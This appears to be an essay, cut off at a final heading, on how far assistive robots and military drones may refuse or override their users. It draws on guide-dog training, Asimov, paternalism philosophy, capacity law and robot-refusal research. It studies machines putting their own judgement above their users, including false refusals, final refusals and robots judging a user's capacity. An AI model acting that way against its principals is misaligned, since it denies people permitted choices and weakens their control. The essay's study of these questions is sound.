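# How Far Robots May Act Against a User's Will, in Assistance and in War

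## What it means for a robot to act against a user's will

Engineers can build a robot to carry out or decline a command that would hurt someone. This choice arises for robots that assist people in daily life, such as guides, carers and self-driving taxis, and for weapons under military command. A robot that always obeys will sometimes do harm on command, but one that can decline will sometimes refuse without good reason or take a decision away from the person entitled to make it.

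Two cases, one from assistance and one from war, show the range. In the first, a blind pedestrian stands at a crossing with a robot guide. The pedestrian has a green light and says "go", but the robot's sensors detect a car that is about to run the red light. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives this case as its first example of a command that a machine might decline. In the second, an officer orders an armed drone to strike a building, but the drone's sensors show that the building is full of civilians.

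Each machine has information that counts against the command. A guide robot that refuses to cross disobeys the pedestrian's command but serves the will behind it, because the pedestrian wants to reach the far kerb unhurt. The officer wants the building hit, so a drone that holds fire goes against both the command and the will, for the sake of people who had no say. An argument that justifies the guide's refusal may therefore fail to justify the drone's.

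### Refusal and two kinds of override

A robot refuses a command when it understands the command and could carry it out but deliberately does not, as when a guide robot stands still or a drone holds fire. In a machine override, the machine replaces a person's control action with its own, as when a car brakes or steers against its driver's input. In a human override, a person makes a machine comply after it has refused, or takes control back from it.

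Writers use "override" both for robots overriding people and for people overriding robots, which causes much confusion. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes both software agents that override their human teammates' instructions and warehouse robots whose supervisors can override them. The direction matters because the errors differ. A robot that wrongly refuses fails to act, whereas a car that wrongly brakes or swerves can cause a crash that no person initiated.

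Refusal and machine override are harder to tell apart with handheld tools. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a smart drill that stops its user from drilling through a pipe marked on the floor plans. Although the drill only stops, this is a machine override because the user is still pushing. The paper also describes a handheld robot for laying coloured tiles. When its user tries to pick up one black tile too many, the robot will not take it and points to the red stack, which is closer to a refusal with a suggestion.

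A robot's refusal is overridable if the person can reverse it by insisting, and final otherwise. In one example from Slavkovik and colleagues, a robot taxi on the way to a hospital declines to make an illegal U-turn until the passenger forces it to. They are less settled about the robot guide. At one point they class the red-light crossing among the cases where the person should have no power to command the machine, but later they argue that a refusal meant to protect the person who gave the command should be overridable.

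### Whose command, and whose risk

The person who commands a robot may not own it, and may not be the person it endangers. The user is the person the robot serves and takes commands from, like the pedestrian at the crossing. The owner is the person or company the robot belongs to. Slavkovik and colleagues imagine a passenger who asks a robot taxi to leave the road, which is safe for the passenger but will damage the car, and ask, "whose machine is this to damage?"

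An operator controls or supervises a machine, often on someone else's behalf. A commander orders the use of force and may never touch the controls. A third party is anyone a command may harm who neither gave it nor accepted the risk, such as civilians in a building or a worker standing next to an industrial robot. Slavkovik and colleagues would not let a user force through a command that endangers third parties, because third parties cannot consent to the danger as an operator can.

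This list leaves out the developer, and some critics think the omission is misleading. They argue that a machine cannot disobey, because its programmers told it to do whatever it does. Mirsky replies that the robot disobeys the user, whoever wrote the software. That seems right, but the objection still matters because a robot's refusal usually follows from an earlier decision by a developer, an owner or a regulator. The dispute is therefore partly between the user and people who are not present.

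In the military case, a United Nations group of governmental experts has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons. Its chair replaced "user" with "operator" in the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally characterizes it in similar terms, as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, urged states not to weaken the characterization in the group's draft report.

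The drone in the opening case got its target from an officer, so it may not be an autonomous weapon. Choosing targets and refusing them are separate abilities, and a weapon could have either without the other.

### Four outcomes

A command is either harmful or harmless, and the robot either obeys or refuses.

| | The robot obeys | The robot refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless command** | Right obedience | False refusal |
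| **Harmful command** | Missed refusal | Right refusal |

Nearly every successful strike does harm, so in war "harmful" has to mean causing harm that the law forbids, and a "harmless" command is a lawful one.

If the robot fails to refuse at the crossing when a car is coming, the pedestrian can be hit. If it refuses when the road is empty, the pedestrian waits unnecessarily. This does little harm once, but a great deal if it happens every day and the pedestrian can no longer count on getting to work. The pedestrian bears nearly all the harm from both kinds of error, which is a reason to let them decide how cautious the robot should be.

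The drone's two kinds of error harm different people. A missed refusal kills civilians, while a false refusal may kill soldiers who needed the strike to survive, or other civilians whom those soldiers were defending. Nobody in this case risks both harms, so nobody can decide how to balance them simply by choosing for themselves.

To use the table, someone must also be able to say which commands were harmful. Slavkovik and colleagues borrow the example of an alcoholic who asks a household robot for a beer. People who think adults may ruin their own health will count serving it as right obedience, while others will count it as a missed refusal, and better sensors would not settle that disagreement.

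### Grounds for acting against a command

A robot might act against a command because obeying would harm the user, as at the crossing, or because it would harm a third party or leave one in danger. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a nurse robot that ignores a request for water because a patient nearby is going into cardiac arrest. A robot might also refuse on legal or moral grounds, without identifying a particular victim. Their robot taxi declines an illegal U-turn on an empty street where no camera or police officer would see it, and their office assistant declines to send phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

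These grounds can overlap. Two apply in the drone case, since the strike would kill third parties and may also be illegal. Separating them still helps, because the ground affects who could waive the objection. A pedestrian can accept a risk to himself or herself, but an officer cannot accept one on behalf of the people in the building.

Inability is not disobedience. If the robot brings no sandwich because its battery is flat or the fridge is empty, the owner may well feel that it has refused. Slavkovik and colleagues use "refuses" for both examples, but then set them apart as cases where the machine has no real choice. Mirsky uses "perceived disobedience" for a factory arm that halts because of a faulty motor. A breakdown involves no judgement that could be right or wrong, and insisting will not fix it. Anyone who counts breakdowns as refusals will get the rate of false refusals wrong and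 blame the robot's judgement for mechanical faults.

### Asimov's laws and the guide dog

The best-known rules for robots, the Three Laws of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, limit obedience. Asimov introduced the First Law by itself in a story of May 1941 and stated all three in March 1942, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

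Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), the story that sets out all three laws, also shows that their ordering can produce strange results. On Mercury, a robot called Speedy is circling a pool of selenium, which two engineers need to stay alive. One of them gave the order to fetch the selenium too casually, and the makers had strengthened the Third Law in this model because it was so expensive. The order and the Third Law therefore balance, and Speedy neither obeys nor refuses. A safeguard meant to protect the owner's investment has put the users' lives in danger.

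Gregory Powell, the other engineer, then deliberately walks into the lethal sunlight, betting that the danger to him will bring Speedy to its senses. An older robot, which is not supposed to move without a rider, comes to rescue him instead. Powell orders it to stay away and it keeps coming. This is a final refusal. Powell chose the risk knowingly and for a good reason, but the First Law makes no exception for that. The law is also not much help with the drone, because it forbids every strike that would injure a person, lawful or not. Taken literally, it bans robot weapons, so the question of which orders they should refuse never arises.

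The guide dog is an older and more useful model than Asimov's robots. Dorothy Harrison Eustis, an American who trained police dogs in Switzerland, visited a school in Potsdam that supplied dogs to German soldiers blinded in the First World War. She wrote in a 1927 article, which The Saturday Evening Post reprinted in *The Post Article That Launched the Seeing Eye Program* (2016), that the dog needs perfect obedience "and yet he cannot be a machine". Morris Frank, a young blind American, read the article and asked her for help. In June 1928 he crossed a dangerous New York street with his dog Buddy in front of reporters, and in January 1929 he and Eustis incorporated their guide-dog school (The Seeing Eye, *Our History*).

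Guide dog trainers call the key skill intelligent disobedience: disobeying an instruction to serve the safety or deeper aim of the person who gave it. Instructors at The Seeing Eye teach dogs to ignore a command that would endanger the team, such as a command to step off a subway platform when no train is there (The Seeing Eye, *Stage 3*, 2024). At a crossing, the handler listens to the traffic and decides when to say "forward", while the dog watches for cars that turn or run the light and disobeys until the way is clear (The Seeing Eye, *Seeing Eye Dogs*).

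This all depends on the dog knowing something the handler doesn't. *See Spot Guide* (2024), a study that adapts Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to guide blind people, makes the same point with the examples of a speeding car and a sudden drop. It compares the two guides and lists intelligent disobedience as an ability of the dog, but only as "possible" for the robot. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the relationship as a formal game between a human leader and a follower that can prevent harm. The game is meant as a test bed for training software to intervene. Real streets are harder than the game because the set of safe actions changes from moment to moment.

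Guide dogs make both kinds of error. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a guide-dog school's manual for handlers, recommends regular practice in which the handler says "forward" just as a car pulls across. If handlers do this too often, the dog begins to "stick" at kerbs, which is a false refusal, and the manual tells them to stop the drill for a few days. It also warns that they can never count on the dog to respond correctly to traffic. A handler who habitually overrides the dog by pushing it into the road can weaken its ability to refuse, because the dog learns that the handler wants instant obedience and stops checking for traffic.

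Michael Lenehan reports something similar in *Four Ways to Walk a Dog*. Pete Jackson, an instructor at The Seeing Eye, told him that harsher correction produces a dog that is "too obedient" and reluctant to disobey in the street. When Jackson used less force, his dogs were slower to learn to fetch but a little faster to learn guide work. This is one trainer's impression of eight dogs, not an experiment, but it fits the manual.

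### Standards for judging a refusal

The dog's authority is also narrow. In Potsdam, Eustis followed a blind man whose dog guided him safely through the city traffic but did not interfere with his smoking. When he seemed to have smoked his last cigarette, the dog led him to the tobacconist.

A robot that hid the cigarettes would be acting paternalistically, which means interfering with a person's choice against their will and for their own good. The entry on *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the main division, between soft and hard paternalism, with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. The pedestrian at the crossing does not know about the car,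 so soft paternalism allows the guide's refusal. The smoker and the drinker usually know the danger, so soft paternalism usually does not allow a robot to stop them. The drone's refusal is not paternalistic, because it protects people other than the person it disobeys.

Whether a choice deserves this respect also depends on decision-making capacity, a person's ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires that the person be able to retain the information relevant to the decision. Under the Act, others must presume that a person has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough to show it. A care robot built to that standard could not conclude from a foolish command alone that its user lacks capacity.

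For weapons, the standard comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) lists three basic rules. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military targets at all times. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. According to ICRC's *These are the three basic principles of IHL*, precautions require everyone who plans or carries out an attack to take constant care to spare civilians.

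These rules make the drone case less clear than it first looked. If the building is only a block of flats, distinction forbids the strike. If there is an enemy headquarters in the basement, counting the civilians upstairs is not enough to decide, because someone must weigh their deaths against the military advantage, and the officer may have information about that advantage that the drone lacks. The robot at the crossing has the one fact its user is missing, whereas the drone and the officer may each have part of the information they need.

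### The positions

In assistance, one view is that the robot may warn and object, but a user with decision-making capacity has the final say. The opposing view is that the robot should refuse harmful commands, especially when the user cannot see the danger or someone else would be harmed. On weapons, some authors want machines that refuse unlawful orders, much as soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one that any reasonable soldier would recognize as illegal. Others would leave people to decide both when to attack and when to hold back. Many of them ask for meaningful human control, which means that people understand and influence a use of force enough for it to count as their decision. Supporters of these four positions disagree about whose judgement is more reliable, what the record of overrides shows, how people respond when a machine refuses, and who should make the final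 decision and be responsible for the result.

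## The case for giving the assisted person the final say

People who would give the assisted person the final say hold that an adult in a powered wheelchair has the same right to go down a high kerb without anyone's permission as an adult who can walk. Her need for a machine to get down the kerb has no bearing on her judgement. On this view, a robot may warn her and ask whether she is sure, but if she has decision-making capacity and insists, it should do what she asked.

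### Control over one's own assistance

Disabled people first made this argument about human helpers. In *Towards an operational definition of Personal Assistance*, Ratzka (1992), who needs such help, complains that people confuse physical dependence with an inability to decide. They treat someone who cannot pull up his own trousers like a small child in other respects too. Yet most people leave car repairs to a mechanic, and nobody thinks them less able to run their lives. Ratzka's remedy is "personal assistance", in which "the user is the boss" and decides who works, on which tasks, when, where and how.

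The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which oversees the disability convention, agrees. Its *General comment No. 5* (2017) defines independence as freedom to choose and control, whether or not a person can carry out daily activities alone. That freedom includes the right to take risks and make mistakes, according to earlier committee guidelines reported in UN News's *Respect right of persons with disabilities to make their own choices* (2014).

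One weakness in comparing a robot to a paid assistant is that a human assistant can refuse a dangerous order, and the boss can then only look for another assistant. A wheelchair is more like a pair of legs, in that it goes where the user steers it. A robot that lifts, fetches, talks and summons help is partly like an assistant and partly like a wheelchair, so "the user is the boss" does not by itself show that it should obey every order.

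### Six values, with autonomy first

The fullest version of the position for robots comes from Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*. They wrote it for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot for frail older people who live alone and have little or no cognitive impairment. Care-O-bot fetches and carries, gives reminders and can call for help after a fall. Sorell and Draper want the design of such robots to promote six values:

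- **Autonomy:** being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them.
- **Independence:** being able to carry out one's goals without other people's permission, assistance or material resources.
- **Enablement:** possessing, or being able to get, whatever one needs to act on one's goals.
- **Safety:** being able to keep clear of pain and injury without much difficulty.
- **Privacy:** being able to live as one chooses with nobody watching.
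- **Social connectedness:** keeping in regular touch with the people one cares about, and being able to meet new people safely if one wants to.

The people these robots serve can have autonomy without independence. A man who cannot stand up unaided, for example, may still decide for himself when to get up.

Sorell and Draper start from the freedoms that able-bodied adults already have and ask what could justify taking them away later in life. Old age would have to make people less able to run their own lives. Only cognitive impairment would do that, and many old people have none. Slowness and forgetfulness aren't enough, because younger adults who are slow or forgetful still make their own decisions.

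Sorell and Draper rank autonomy first, but they agree that a lifting robot should not obey a user who tells it to drop him over the side of a high balcony. This might suggest that safety comes first, but they reply that few threats to safety are like this one. Someone may reasonably prefer a week of bruises to using a walker or staying in a chair. Almost everything a frail person does carries some risk, so a robot that always put safety first would leave its user very little to decide. Sorell and Draper conclude that autonomy "should normally be the ruling value" and that the bar for overriding it should be high, even though a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90.

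Because the user should have the final say, the robot should be designed so that users can switch off its prompts to use a walking frame. If a flood sensor goes off, the robot may shut off the water, but it should then ask the user, not an outsider, what to do next. It should not normally report on the user, though Sorell and Draper allow that it may sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes.

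They also allow a robot to refuse tasks that the user could reasonably do for herself, especially if she agreed to this when the robot arrived. Ratzka seems more consistent on this point. He describes people who spend the whole morning washing and dressing unaided and have no strength left for a job. A user who prefers to save her energy for something else is making the kind of choice that autonomy is supposed to protect.

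Carers might object that if a user chooses to risk a fall, her daughter may have to nurse her for weeks. Sorell and Draper are not persuaded that autonomous older people necessarily overburden their carers, and they put the burden of proof on carers who want a veto. This position is fairly easy to defend because their framework covers only moderate physical disability, which leaves out the people who need the most care.

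### Mill, Dworkin and Feinberg

A robot may have better information than its user, but whether that justifies overriding the user depends on why people should be free to take risks. Gerald Dworkin (1971), in *Paternalism*, finds two separate arguments for this freedom in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. The first is that people know their own circumstances best and care most about their own good, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. Dworkin thinks this supports only a presumption against interfering, since people are sometimes plainly wrong about their interests. The presumption is weaker still when the robot has better information than the user, as a chair with a good tilt sensor might.

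Mill also argues that choosing is valuable in itself. In his view, a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is wise. Supporters of giving the user the final say need this argument because better sensors would not weaken it.

Dworkin allows some paternalism. He asks which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance, as insurance against their own ignorance and weakness of will. The strongest candidates, in his view, are restrictions on decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. He also thinks it matters what a restriction takes away. Requiring a seat belt barely affects a drive, while banning mountaineering may take away something central to a person's life. He places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to impose a restriction, and requires them to use the least restrictive means, even if it is expensive or inconvenient.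 Under that rule, a robot would try a warning before a refusal, and a refusal the user can override before a final one.

In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg prefers a stricter reading of Mill, which gives each person a sovereignty like a country's over its territory, including the right to be wrong. Malm (2005) explains that such sovereignty is all or nothing, so it makes no difference how large the harm is or how little coercion would prevent it.

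In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg rejects hard paternalism but accepts soft paternalism, which allows interference when ignorance, drugs, pressure or anything else makes a choice substantially nonvoluntary. He doubts that this is really paternalism, because it does not override the person's own will.

Dworkin and Feinberg were both writing mainly about law. A law against some risk usually works by threatening a penalty, and a determined person can still break it, but a wheelchair that stops leaves its user unable to go on. If anything, this difference strengthens the case for caution about building refusals into machines.

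### A wheelchair at a steep kerb

Suppose a woman orders her powered wheelchair down a steep kerb because her bus is about to leave. She knows the kerb, the road is empty, and the worst likely injury is a bruised arm. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, lists five things to weigh in judging a risk: how probable the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the action is to achieve its goal, how much the goal matters to the person, and whether a safer way exists. The chair could estimate the chance of tipping, the likely injury and the distance to the nearest dropped kerb, but it can't measure how much she wants to catch this bus. It could ask her, but it would then be relying on her judgement anyway, so it should warn her and follow her order.

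A robot would be justified in refusing the person it assists if her request involved a danger she did not know about or a danger to somebody else. Whether a greater danger to her would also justify refusal is disputed.

Suppose a wheelchair user mistakes a steep kerb for a ramp at dusk. Because she doesn't know about the kerb, she hasn't chosen to go down it, and the chair may stop even if she risks nothing worse than a bruise. Mill would stop a man who doesn't know that the bridge ahead is damaged for the same reason. But she must be able to override the refusal. Once the chair has told her about the kerb and she repeats the order, that reason for stopping no longer applies.

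Now suppose that she knows about the kerb but a child is crouching in the road below it. The chair may refuse for as long as the child is there, even if she insists, because the risk is not hers to accept. Every moving wheelchair puts passers-by at a slight risk, so a designer would need a threshold for refusal. A plausible one is the level of risk that people on a pavement ordinarily accept from one another.

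In a final case, there is no child, and the kerb is high enough that a fall could break the user's hip. Feinberg would still leave the choice to her. But the more unreasonable a risk looks, the more reason there is to doubt that she means it, so the chair may question her more closely before it moves. Sorell and Draper let a threat to life or physical well-being outweigh autonomy, so they would permit the chair to refuse if the danger were great enough, but they don't say whether a broken hip is enough. Supporters of the user's final say therefore disagree about whether a risk can be serious enough to override it, and the chair's design will depend on which view the designer follows.

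If public expense counted as harm to a third party, a robot could refuse to fetch cigarettes or butter, and people would have little right left to take risks. An opponent could reply that a person's fall does affect others, because an ambulance will come and the public may pay for the hospital. A Rhode Island court used similar reasoning to uphold a motorcycle helmet law, but Dworkin calls that reasoning very dubious.

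### Relational autonomy and the ROB-IN robot

Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, starts from a relational account of autonomy, in which people's ability to run their own lives grows or shrinks with their relationships. This account fits a woman whose daughter cooks for her and whose nurse visits on Tuesdays better than Feinberg's sovereign individual does. It holds that people need to understand their own condition, have confidence in their judgement, and have others they can ask and trust. Liedo applies it to ROB-IN, a publicly funded Spanish project to build a home robot that would bring things, call relatives, run exercises and gather health information for caregivers.

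Liedo concludes that the robot should never overrule a competent user on its own, even on a relational account, which might seem friendlier to paternalism because it treats other people's involvement as part of deciding well. For example, the robot may have reliable information that its user should avoid salt, while the user forgets, feels fine or decides not to bother. People could argue about whether a relative may legitimately keep the salt away from her, but Liedo thinks the robot would have no legitimate claim to do so.

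Ho gives the main reason in *Moral difference between humans and robots*, arguing that humans have a kind of moral reason that robots lack, so an act can be permissible for a human and wrong for a robot. As Liedo explains it, paternalism is acceptable only within certain relationships. A parent may tell a child to stop eating sweets, but it is much less clear that a stranger may. A robot cannot have the kind of relationship that would give it the standing to do so. Liedo adds that the user's family and doctors are still there to deal with these conflicts, so nobody needs to leave them to a robot.

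Ho's argument rules out a robot hiding the salt from its user, but not a wheelchair stopping its user at a kerb they have not noticed. Mill let "anyone else", as well as a public officer, hold back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. A stranger needs no special relationship to stop someone who is unaware of a danger, and a wheelchair should not need one either.

Liedo's one exception is that a robot may take part in paternalistic actions that people decide on, if those actions are acceptable by the standards for human paternalism. The effect of this exception depends on what counts as taking part. The robot might, with the user's agreement, give her doctor a record of her salty meals, and the doctor might then try to change her mind. That fits well with Liedo's other conditions, such as sharing health information only with people the user trusts. But if the user's daughter told the robot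 to stop bringing the salt, the robot would enforce the daughter's decision at every meal, whether or not the daughter was there to see how her mother took it. If a single instruction counted as human supervision, Liedo's ban would have little effect.

### When capacity is in doubt

Sorell and Draper's framework and Liedo's analysis are both about users who have capacity. Liedo says that someone who loses capacity is no longer a suitable user for this type of robot. This restriction keeps the principle simple, but some people will develop dementia after they get the robot and will keep giving it orders.

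In *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, a later report for the same project, Draper and Sorell (2014) argue that coercion cannot wrong people without capacity in the way it wrongs others, because it does not undermine their autonomy. It can still distress them and make them fear the services meant to help them. Feinberg sees no reason to stop a drunk or mentally ill person from walking home along a safe street, because even an impaired choice should be protected unless it is dangerous. So a diagnosis of dementia would not give a robot a general right to refuse orders. It should still bring tea at three in the morning, though it might be justified in refusing to unlock the door on a freezing night.

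Some disability campaigners reject the capacity threshold altogether. CHRUSP's *Legal Capacity and Support*, an advocacy group's summary of the United Nations committee's guidance, holds that no one may restrict a person's legal capacity because of poor decision-making skills. If nobody can establish what the person wants, even after a serious effort to support her, others should act on the best interpretation of her will. This conflicts with the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, which lets others decide in the best interests of a person who lacks capacity. A robot's designers would ask what is good for her under the Act, but what she would want under the campaigners' reading.

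Capacity can also come and go. Feinberg imagines a man who agrees to something dangerous while drunk and agrees to it again the next morning, sober and fully informed. The first agreement justifies waiting until he is sober, but the second removes the reason to wait. If a user is confused in the evenings, a robot could likewise put off a dangerous request and ask again after breakfast. Delay works when a decision is irreversible and not urgent, but it doesn't help a user who has to act right away, for example to catch a bus.

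Coercion is an easier case in principle. If a visitor threatens a user until she tells the robot to hand over her painkillers, the order is not her choice, and refusing it does not go against her will. But such cases can be hard to recognize. Sorell and Draper describe an older person with a younger visitor whom the family suspects of being after money, and they treat the visits as the older person's own business. The family's dislike of a friendship is not evidence of coercion, as a threat would be, and a robot that relied on the relatives' idea of normal company would mistake the friendship for coercion.

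Self-harm is the hardest case for giving the assisted person the final say. Sorell and Draper would have the robot refuse the order at the balcony because it could not normally tell whether the request was competent and autonomous. Feinberg likewise presumes that a wish to die is not voluntary until someone shows otherwise, and he would leave that to an official tribunal. Dworkin suggests a compulsory waiting period and imagines a board that would have to meet the person but whose approval would not be required. These arguments all support a pause for checking, but they give no reason to keep refusing once a careful check has found the choice to be the person's own.

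If a user cannot move without the robot, its refusal to help them die is almost the same as restraining them. Another reply, that declining to help someone die is different from preventing it, is true of a friend but hardly applies to such a robot. The claim that needing a machine takes nothing away from a person's rights is hardest to defend in this case.

### Instructions given in advance

Sometimes the user wants the robot to refuse him. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who knows what the Sirens' song will do to him, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. When he begs to be untied, the sailors may refuse, because this is the change of mind he wanted to guard against. Similarly, if an alcoholic told his household robot last week to refuse him beer, the robot enforces his own decision by refusing when he asks for one. In *Internal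 and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes more generally between judging a person mistaken by the person's own standards and judging them mistaken by outside standards.

Mill gives a reason to doubt that last week's decision should count for more than tonight's. He thought people are the best judges of their own interests when they judge from present experience, but much less so when they bind themselves irrevocably about a distant future. Odysseus's instruction avoids this problem because it covers one foreseeable temptation and ends when the ship has passed the Sirens. A drinker's instruction could be just as narrow if it covered only certain evenings, lapsed after a month, and could be cancelled on any morning when he is sober. An order to "keep me healthy, whatever I say later" has none of these limits and would in effect make the robot the user's guardian.

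Draper and Sorell would extend the idea to an agreement between the user and the robot's supplier. They argue that holding people to agreements they willingly made does not undermine their autonomy, and many of the older people and carers they consulted agreed. But such an agreement might not be willing if signing it were the only way to get help at home. Ratzka lists the lack of any alternative and rules the user cannot control among the features of an institution, and a robot supplied on those terms would bring these features into the user's home.

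### Should a robot assess capacity?

Nearly all of these replies require someone to judge whether a choice is really the user's own. The robot is an obvious candidate, because it is there at all hours and could notice that its user has become confused since yesterday. Sorell and Draper doubted that it could make this judgment. They were writing in 2014 about Care-O-bot, which could barely converse, and Draper and Sorell's later report adds that a robot can only simulate discussion. Language models can now hold the kind of conversation that Care-O-bot could not, so the technical part of this objection is much weaker.

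The objection about authority remains. If a robot finds that its user lacks capacity, she loses control over it, and her only way to contest the finding may be to argue with the machine that made it. The manufacturer may also fear a lawsuit over an injury more than a complaint about a needless refusal, and so have a reason to set the test too strictly. A robot that examined its user after every odd request would reverse the presumption of capacity, because she would have to keep proving that she is fit to decide.

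A more modest role for the robot avoids most of these problems. It can check whether the user knows about a particular danger, as Mill's passer-by would with someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If an order looks dangerous and irreversible, the robot can briefly delay carrying it out and call a person the user chose in advance. That person, a doctor or a court can then assess whether the user is capable of making that decision, and she can argue her case to someone other than the robot.

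## The case for assistive robots that refuse harmful commands

Even when the assisted person has the final say, a robot can refuse a command if she does not know about a danger or if the danger threatens somebody else. People who want robots to refuse harmful commands think such cases are common. Humans give mistaken, careless or malicious orders, and a robot that obeys every order will carry those out. The robot may also have information that the speaker lacks, as the guide does at the crossing.

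Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who study how robots and people talk to each other, argue in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017) that robots should refuse harmful commands. In their first example, the distracted owner of a household robot tells it to pour the olive oil, not realizing that the robot is still in the kitchen. It pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire. In the second, an elderly woman falls asleep on a park bench, and a prankster sends her robot to buy him a pizza. In the third, a man who is late for work reads his notes instead of watching the icy road and orders his self-driving car to speed up. The car skids into an oncoming vehicle.

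The owner would cancel her order at once if she knew where the robot was. The prankster had no right to give the robot orders, and the driver was risking other people's lives. Someone who believes the user should have the final say could therefore accept a refusal in all three cases. The examples show that robots shouldn't obey every command, but they don't settle what a robot should do when a well-informed person insists on taking a risk only to themselves.

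Refusal can also help a robot do what the person actually needs. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues blame Speedy's endless circling in Asimov's story on bad communication rather than on the Three Laws. In their rewritten scene, Speedy objects that it could be damaged by vapours near the selenium. This brief refusal prompts the engineer to add what his order left out, that the crew may die without selenium, and Speedy goes to get it.

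### Five tests for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, turn the argument into a procedure. A robot should accept a command only if it passes five tests:

1. **Knowledge:** does the robot know how to do this?
2. **Capacity:** is it physically able to do this now, and is it normally able to?
3. **Goal priority and timing:** can it do this right now?
4. **Social role and obligation:** does its role oblige it to do this?
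5. **Normative permissibility:** would doing this violate any norm, meaning a rule about what is acceptable?

A robot that fails the first or second test cannot obey, which is different from refusing. Briggs and colleagues expect little argument about the first three tests, so they defend the other two with examples of robots that obey when they shouldn't. One robot follows a stranger in the street who says "please follow me". Another should stay in the common area of a care home but leaves with a resident who asks for help. A contractor asks a third for one more plank, and it pulls a board off the neighbour's fence.

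In Briggs and Scheutz's program, a supervisor can give the robot ordinary commands, but only an administrator can give certain reserved ones. The program combines the last two tests in a single rule, under which the robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and it has no permission to decline. It has permission to decline any action that could harm an agent, including the robot itself.

### At the edge of a table

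Briggs and Scheutz tested the program on a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall, standing on a table. It sat down and stood up on command, because the speaker had the authority to give the orders and the robot had no information that obeying would be dangerous. The speaker then told it to walk forward, towards the edge of the table.

At first this command passes the tests too. The robot has a walking routine, and nothing in its memory marks walking as dangerous. But the routine switches on the sonar sensors, which detect no surface ahead. The routine then stops and stores the reason, and the robot says it cannot walk forward because there is "no support ahead".

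When the speaker repeats the command, the robot now has the missing surface in its memory, along with a rule that links walking over an edge to possible harm. The command therefore fails the fifth test before the walking routine starts, and the robot objects that it is unsafe. The speaker promises to catch the robot. The rule allows exceptions, and the promise counts as one, so when the speaker gives the command again, the robot walks off the table into the speaker's arms.

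The robot changed its decision when the person gave a reason, but not when they only repeated the order. Its refusal therefore fell somewhere between one the user can override and one that is final. This compromise is attractive for assistance because the person often knows something the robot does not. For example, a wheelchair user could tell the chair that a friend is waiting at the foot of the kerb, which would give the chair grounds for going ahead.

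The demonstration has limits. The robot acted on the promise without checking it, and the Scientific American article acknowledges that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. It was also protecting only itself. Its rule ignores how likely or serious a harm is. Taken literally, a rule against anything that could "possibly" harm someone would let a robot refuse to carry a cup of hot tea.

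### The plan behind the command

Briggs and Scheutz's robot examines one command at a time. Mirsky and Stone (2021) write in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* that a guide robot needs to know what the command is for. They divide intelligent disobedience into five steps and apply them to an example in which a blind handler wants to cross a road as a car approaches. The handler says "hop up", the usual command for urging on a guide dog that has stopped.

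1. **Global objectives:** the robot has standing aims, above all to keep the handler safe.
2. **Local objectives:** it works out what the handler wants now, which is to reach a particular destination.
3. **Plan recognition:** it works out how the handler means to get there. There may be several crossings nearby, so it must identify the one that the handler has in mind.
4. **Consistency check:** it compares the plan with its standing aims and finds that stepping forward now would endanger the handler.
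5. **Mediation:** it decides what to do about the conflict. It can stop and wait for the car to pass, or lead the handler to a different crossing.

This approach adds the second and third steps. Mirsky and Stone do not count a wheelchair that stops before hitting a wall as intelligently disobedient, because it does not need to know where its user is going. In a later example from Mirsky, the handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself, but the route leads to a crossing that the handler cannot safely use. A robot that understands the plan can suggest another route before they get there.

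Mediation can also be physical. The robot has to hold the handler back without hurting them, and a slow drift off the pavement calls for less force than a passing car. Mirsky and Stone want the robot to refuse even if the handler keeps saying "hop up", and to make the final decision in certain hazardous situations. There may be no time to explain such a refusal, but it need last only until the car has gone, which makes it much easier to defend than a permanent one.

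### A bag that may contain cigarettes

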